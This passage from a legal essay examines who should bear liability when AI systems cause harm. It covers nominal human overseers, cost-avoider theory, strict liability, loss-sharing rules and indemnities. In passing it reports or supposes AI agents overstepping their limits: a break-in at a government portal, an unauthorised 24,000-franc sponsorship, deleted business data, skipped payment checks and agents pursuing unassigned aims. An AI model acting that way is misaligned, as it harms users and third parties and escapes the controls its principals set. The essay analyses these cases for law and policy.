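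A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It could cover the break-in by OpenAI's agent at Australia's Medicare portal. Its reach would depend largely on whether a final version required proof of carelessness. Strict liability, which doesn't require that proof, would let third parties recover damages even when everyone took reasonable care, but it could also make a developer pay for a danger created by a deployer who had disabled the model's safeguards.

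### Which rules would detect a nominal overseer

Replacing a competent overseer with someone who can't do the job produces quite different results under these laws:

| Rule | What the rule tests | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the design enables oversight | None for the developer |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The overseer's competence, training, authority and support | The deployer breaches its duty |
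| GDPR after *SCHUFA* | How strongly the decision draws on the score | None, unless she follows the score more closely |
| UK data law of 2025 | Whether human involvement is meaningful | The decision may count as solely automated |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The defect and the manufacturer's control | None for the developer's liability to the victim |
| UK user-in-charge rules | Her position in the car and the transition period | None for driving offences until the period ends |
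| German technical supervisor rules | Qualifications and performance of listed duties | The keeper may breach its duty, and the victim can recover either way |
| California's AB 316 | Whether the defence relies on the AI's autonomy | None |

A rule that ignores the overseer's ability can be reasonable. The British user-in-charge can be immune while reading a newspaper because the car must be safe without her attention. Product liability law can ignore the pharmacist's skill because it concerns what the developer sold. Such a rule is dangerous when an organisation relies on a person to catch errors and the law treats her appointment as proof that she can do so.

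Article 26 addresses that danger most directly, but an overseer could meet its requirements for competence, training and authority and still have only seven seconds for each decision. To find a breach, a regulator would have to treat time as part of "necessary support". The German rules are more complete for the vehicles they cover. They give the supervisor decisions that a person can make, require the vehicle to warn her in time, and let an injured pedestrian claim compensation from the vehicle's keeper even if the supervisor does everything right.

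## Matching responsibility to the power to prevent harm

Few of these statutes make liability depend on what an overseer could actually have done, but judges could still consider it when they decide claims. The case for doing so has three steps:

1. The law should put the cost of a harm on whoever could have prevented it at reasonable cost.
2. A label such as "in the loop" doesn't show who that was.
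3. A court should therefore examine what each party had the power to do.

The second step is the easiest to defend. In the payments example, a one-hour hold gave the monitor more power to prevent harm than the clerk had, though every label stayed the same. The first step is more open to dispute.

### Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, partly by making the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could avoid accidents at the lowest cost, pay for them. In 1972 he and Jon Hirschoff added that a court only has to decide who was best placed both to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison. The court doesn't have to work out the right precaution itself.

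Hand's formula, by contrast, tests one party's precaution at a time. Suppose late alerts cost the clients of each company that uses the payments agent £40,000 a year. A company could prevent this loss by holding every payment for an hour, which would cost it £15,000 a year. The developer could fix the alerts for £50,000, or £250 for each of its 200 customers. Under Hand's formula, both the company and the developer are careless, whereas Calabresi would choose the developer because its fix costs less per customer.

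If the developer alone had to pay, though, the company would have little reason to hold payments while it waited for the fix. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell to argue that a party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. It also criticizes the fact that the person who approves the last step faces liability while the designer of the component that caused the error does not. The first step therefore works better if it covers everyone who could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost, not only the party who could have done so at the lowest cost.

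Ordinary people seem to assign blame in a similar way. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as one where an AI system deleted a business's data. Participants said whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so, then divided the fault in percentages. A party with more of these two features than another received at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with about 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. Answering the questions about obligation and capacity first may have influenced participants' percentages.

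Liability serves to compensate injured people as well as to prevent harm. A hospital that pays for its pharmacist's carelessness may have had no chance of preventing it, but the patient needs the money either way. The argument for matching responsibility to power is a good reason to examine who could have prevented the harm when deciding who was at fault, but it doesn't prove that a party without that power should never pay.

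### Escaping liability by staying powerless

Under such a test, a company might try to avoid responsibility by making itself unable to prevent errors. It could give one clerk 4,000 approvals a day, buy an agent that can't hold payments, and then argue that nobody could have stopped the error. The test should therefore count the power the company had earlier, when it set the clerk's workload. This reasoning needs a limit, because nearly everyone involved in making or selling a system could have done something differently. Most of that limit comes from the words "at reasonable cost". A small shop that uses standard payment software on standard terms may have had no way to avoid the error except by not buying the software.

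Ignorance is a harder problem because preventing harm takes information, so a developer that never looks for a danger has less power to prevent it. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks that are still poorly understood. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat a developer as knowing about any risk that its system's own logs or internal assessments had identified. That rule is fair to a developer that ignored a warning, but it also gives developers a reason to build systems that record fewer warnings.

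Courts can reply that a developer *should* have known about a risk, as they do in ordinary negligence cases. But the claimant then needs evidence of what proper testing would have revealed, and for a new kind of risk there may be none. Ramakrishnan concludes that judges can't solve this problem alone, and that regulators or independent experts must have the power to make developers investigate. He is probably right, because a lawsuit comes too late to make a developer investigate a risk before it causes harm.

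### The cost of proving who had power

To examine how much power someone actually had to prevent harm, a court needs logs, staffing records and probably an expert. Nobody would pay for this evidence over a £900 duplicate payment, and even in a large case the claimant usually starts with none of it.

It would help if courts presumed that the organisation running the system could have prevented the harm, and let it prove otherwise from its own records. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes something similar for missing or selective logs, which a court could treat as evidence of a defective design or as a reason to shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. Yao acknowledges a conflict of interest, because the party most likely to face liability also holds the main evidence.

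When a company's logs are missing, the presumption that it was careless has to be hard to rebut to be effective. A company whose logs would conclusively prove its carelessness gains by losing them, because it can at least try to rebut a presumption. A court could refuse to accept employees' recollections as rebuttal evidence when the company was supposed to have kept a log.

### Overseers with nothing to lose

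If courts excuse overseers who lack the power to prevent harm, some overseers may stop trying to prevent it. The clerk might decide that nobody can check an invoice in seven seconds, and so approve everything without looking.

The law can deal with this by giving the clerk a narrow duty that she can meet. She can stay at her desk, reject a £40,000 stationery bill that should obviously be £400, and tell her manager when she can't keep up. If she fails to do these things, she has been careless, even if she could never have detected a sophisticated fraud. Her employer can also discipline her, which probably worries her more than a lawsuit.

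A long list of duties would defeat the purpose. If the company adds "check every payment for fraud" to her job description, it gives her a task she can't perform, and she is again responsible for harm she can't prevent.

### Saying what the human is for

Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers specify the human's job before anyone starts work, and that they regulate the whole system. They give railways and nuclear reactors as examples of where regulators have done this well. More than forty American government policies require human involvement in algorithmic decisions, according to a count they cite, and they think many of these policies fall into what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In this trap, a policymaker adds a human to fix a weakness in an algorithm but ignores the new problems that arise when the two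 work together.

This would make some claims much easier to decide. Suppose a lender's policy says that a loan officer's job is to give applicants a hearing. A court would have little reason to blame her for an arithmetic error in the credit score. If the policy says her job is to catch errors, the court can ask whether the lender gave her the means to do so.

Crootof and colleagues address policymakers, but in most private companies the deployer defines its staff's roles, which is a weak point in this approach. A company might define a clerk's role as confirming that payments have left the queue, while telling clients that a human checks every transaction. A court should hold the company to what it told the clients.

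### Sorting failures by the log

Yao would classify the interaction between human and machine after the harm has happened. The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan together, and distinguishes:

- Pure tool use, in which a person controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product liability rules apply.
- Joint planning, in which the AI chooses how to pursue a goal that the person has set, or the person carries out what the AI recommends. Yao compares the former to hiring an independent contractor and the latter to a professional relying on a consultant.
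- Autonomous drift, in which the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao would make the developer strictly liable for a design defect.

A court would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would check the log to see whether the person had set a goal, whether a chain of smaller goals or actions connected that goal to the step, whether the agent had permission to take it, and whether it was a high-risk step that nobody had confirmed.

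In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay that, but spent nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, so this was joint planning rather than drift. In Yao's view, a general request for meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment, and the developer or deployer may be liable if the agent had no spending limit and didn't have to ask first.

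The framework has the advantage of basing responsibility on what happened instead of on anyone's job title. Its comparison with independent contractors is less attractive. A client generally isn't liable for how a contractor does the work, so a company could reduce its liability by giving its agent vaguer instructions. Yao partly prevents this by assigning some fault to a user who knowingly grants blanket authority to make payments or sign contracts.

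Yao would also require agents to obtain confirmation before any financially material action. If that rule applied to every invoice, the person confirming them would be in the same position as the clerk with 4,000 approvals a day. The rule makes sense only above a threshold, and somebody with power over the whole system has to set it. Yao accepts that people may get used to confirmation requests and wants researchers to test for this.

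### Strict liability for the developer or deployer

Strict liability would make the organisation pay for harm its system caused, perhaps only if the claimant proves a defect. Nguyen and colleagues cite Justice Traynor's argument in the Californian case *Escola* (1944) that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers.

Strict liability can also follow from Calabresi's principle. If developers are nearly always best placed to prevent a type of harm, a legislature can make them liable for it in every case, so that judges don't have to investigate who could best have prevented each harm. The rule will sometimes hold the wrong party liable, for example when a hospital ignores a safety update, but these mistakes may still cost less than the investigations would.

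It also covers harms that nobody could have prevented at reasonable cost. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that the law can generally allocate responsibility if the user controls the system's output or the developer can foresee its uses and harms. When neither is true, nobody is responsible under a test based on the power to prevent harm, so the victim bears the loss.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main rule because it better accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Suppose dosing software prevents 500 injuries a year and causes 30. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the 30 but receives nothing for preventing the 500 unless hospitals pay more for the software. A court applying negligence can consider both numbers when deciding whether the developer acted reasonably.

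The objection is weaker when customers can pay for the benefits. A hospital that avoids 500 injuries should be willing to pay a price that covers compensation for 30 injuries. The objection is stronger for software that is free or very cheap. Strict liability is easier to justify for a bleeding baby, who had no contract and no choice, than for a business that lost money after negotiating its own terms with the developer.

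### Dividing a £100,000 loss

Several parties may have had the power to prevent the same harm, so courts need rules for dividing the cost. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any liable party. A party that pays more than its share can then claim a contribution from the others. Under several liability, each party owes the victim only its own share.

English courts generally apply joint and several liability when several wrongdoers cause the same indivisible damage. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, they then divide the cost as they think just and equitable, considering each party's responsibility for the damage. American states vary, and some use joint and several liability only for a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury assigned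 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, which took the employer past the state's 60% threshold and made it liable for the full amount.

Suppose the payments company sends £100,000 of a client's money to a fraudster who has changed a supplier's bank details, and nobody can recover it. The developer knew that its agent sometimes skipped the check on new details but told no one. The company did not hold large payments before sending them. The client ignored an email asking it to confirm the change. The clerk did all that anyone could in seven seconds. A court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the developer, 40% to the company and 10% to the client.

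The table includes a rule that some American courts and statutes use, which reallocates an insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault:

| Rule | Company pays | Developer pays | Client bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, if everyone can pay | £40,000 | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| Joint and several, developer insolvent | £90,000 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Several, developer insolvent | £40,000 | £0 | £60,000 |
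| Several with reallocation, developer insolvent | £80,000 | £0 | £20,000 |

The choice of rule hardly matters until somebody can't pay. If the developer can't pay its £50,000, several liability leaves the client with the loss, even though the client had no say in which developer the company used. Joint and several liability lets the client recover it from the company, which also had some power over this risk because it could have checked the developer's accounts or insisted that it carry insurance. That is a good reason to use joint and several liability here, but it doesn't justify applying the rule to a defendant who had 1% of the fault and no choice of partner, and who could still owe nearly everything.

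An English client might have difficulty holding the developer liable, because courts restrict claims for purely financial loss. If the developer owed the client no duty, the company could not claim contribution from the developer under the 1978 Act either, since the Act allows contribution only from someone who is also liable for the client's damage. The company would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

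### The victim's own share

The client's 10% is contributory negligence, a partial defence that reduces damages when the victim was also careless. According to the UK Legal Statement, it applies to AI as it does elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya describes the Statement's example of a person who uses AI to plan a driving route and follows it despite knowing of serious hazards that another route would avoid. Pinsent Masons also reports the examples of a user who ignores the system's instructions and warnings and one who fails to intervene when errors first emerge. The defence can never remove the defendant's liability entirely. Courts are less likely to find non-commercial users careless, according to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

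The example about intervening could apply to an overseer who is also the victim, such as a warehouse worker injured by the robot she is monitoring. Before reducing her damages, a court should ask whether she saw the error in time to press the button.

Someone has to choose percentages like these, however precise they look, and in the United States it is often a jury. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that an AI system's involvement may distort the choice. At first, participants could assign fault to the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% blamed the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the fault again.

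One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The participant then raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the deployer's to 30%, leaving none for the AI. Moving the AI's share to its deployer would have kept the victim at 10%. On a $100,000 loss, the difference would cost the victim $15,000.

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than they would have if the deployer had taken over the AI's whole share. That comparison assumes the deployer should answer for everything the system does. When the researchers allowed for participants simply scaling up everyone's share, the figure fell to 27%. The lower figure is better evidence of a bias, but it rests on only 26 answers. Real jurors would also deliberate and hear from lawyers.

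Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This rule would protect victims when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay. It wouldn't help when jurors shift blame only to the victim, as happened in about a quarter of the answers that had blamed the AI. It could also make a slightly careless user pay an insolvent start-up's share of the damages, so it would be fairer if it covered only organisations.

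### When no single party could have prevented the harm

A test based on power can fail when several parties act carelessly at once. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if at least two companies report missed payments. Three companies' AI systems each send a false report because nobody tested them properly. Each company can truthfully say that the bank would have refused the loan even without its report. Since none of them could have prevented the refusal alone, all three would escape responsibility under a test based only on power.

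The English doctrine of material contribution covers this gap because it doesn't require any one company's report to have been necessary. Mandagere notes that the wrongdoers' combined conduct must still have been necessary for the harm to occur. Judges have mostly applied the doctrine in cases of industrial disease and medical negligence, but according to the Legal Statement, nothing in principle prevents its use for AI.

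Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the Statement's example of two waste plants, one with human staff and one run by an AI system, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. As they summarise it, the example doesn't quite need the doctrine. If neither plant would have crossed the threshold alone, removing either would have prevented the harm, so each was a cause in the ordinary sense. If a third plant discharged the same amount, any two might be enough to cross the threshold, and all three would have the same excuse as the companies that sent the false reports.

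Mills & Reeve distinguish this from the rule about increased risk in *Fairchild* (2002), the asbestos decision that came before *Barker*. That rule applies when nobody can tell who caused the harm, whereas investigators know exactly which companies sent the false reports. The Taskforce thinks courts could extend either approach to AI, but the material contribution principle would need less adaptation.

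It is a sensible exception to the power test. Together, the three companies had the power to prevent the refusal, and each could have tested its own system.

### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can also agree in advance who will pay, for example through an indemnity, in which one party promises to cover another's liability. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect contracts to be the most important source of liability rules in most commercial AI supply chains. These agreements don't bind a victim who didn't sign them, but they can considerably change how much each company ends up paying. If the developer's licence caps its liability to the payments company at £20,000, the payments company pays the client £90,000, recovers £20,000 from the developer and bears the remaining £70,000, despite having only 40% of the responsibility.

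In theory, two well-informed companies would assign the risk to whichever could prevent the harm more cheaply, because that leaves more money for them to share. A small customer who has to accept a large developer's standard terms can't bargain over who bears the risk. An indemnity is also worth little or nothing if the company that gave it is insolvent.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* restricts indemnity contracts between AI developers and deployers for discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influence. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The bill divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, and voids any agreement between them to indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. A developer isn't liable under these rules if the deployer used the system in a way the developer neither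 intended nor marketed, documented, configured or contracted for. This comes close to allocating liability by the power to prevent harm, since a developer can test its product for its advertised purpose but can't anticipate everything a customer might try.

The Colorado law still lets both parties insure themselves. Insurance also shifts the loss, in this case to the insurer, but an insurer can charge more to a company with poor safeguards. Yao suggests insurers could use interaction logs to set premiums. Some companies may not know whether they are covered. Clyde & Co warn of "silent AI" exposure, where a policy does not clearly include or exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions.

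### Can the employer make the overseer pay?

An employer that compensates a victim for its employee's carelessness may be able to recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his own father, who worked with him. The father recovered damages from their employer, which was vicariously liable though it had done nothing wrong itself. The employer's insurers paid and then sued the son in the company's name. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the son had broken an implied term of his employment contract to drive with reasonable care and had to reimburse the full amount.

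Many people thought the result harsh. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. But the decision remains law, and the agreement doesn't bind an employer that pays out of its own funds. If the clerk approved a £40,000 stationery bill that should have been £400, the company could in principle sue her for what it had to pay. Few clerks could pay that much, and suing her would make it harder for the company to hire another clerk.

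*Lister* should apply less fully when the employer designed a job that made the error likely. In *Jones v Manchester Corporation* (1952), a patient died after an inexperienced doctor gave an anaesthetic carelessly. The hospital board wanted the doctor to reimburse everything it had paid. The Court of Appeal refused and left most of the cost with the board, because the board was at fault for leaving the task to someone so inexperienced without proper supervision. The clerk could similarly argue that her employer was at fault for giving her only seven seconds.
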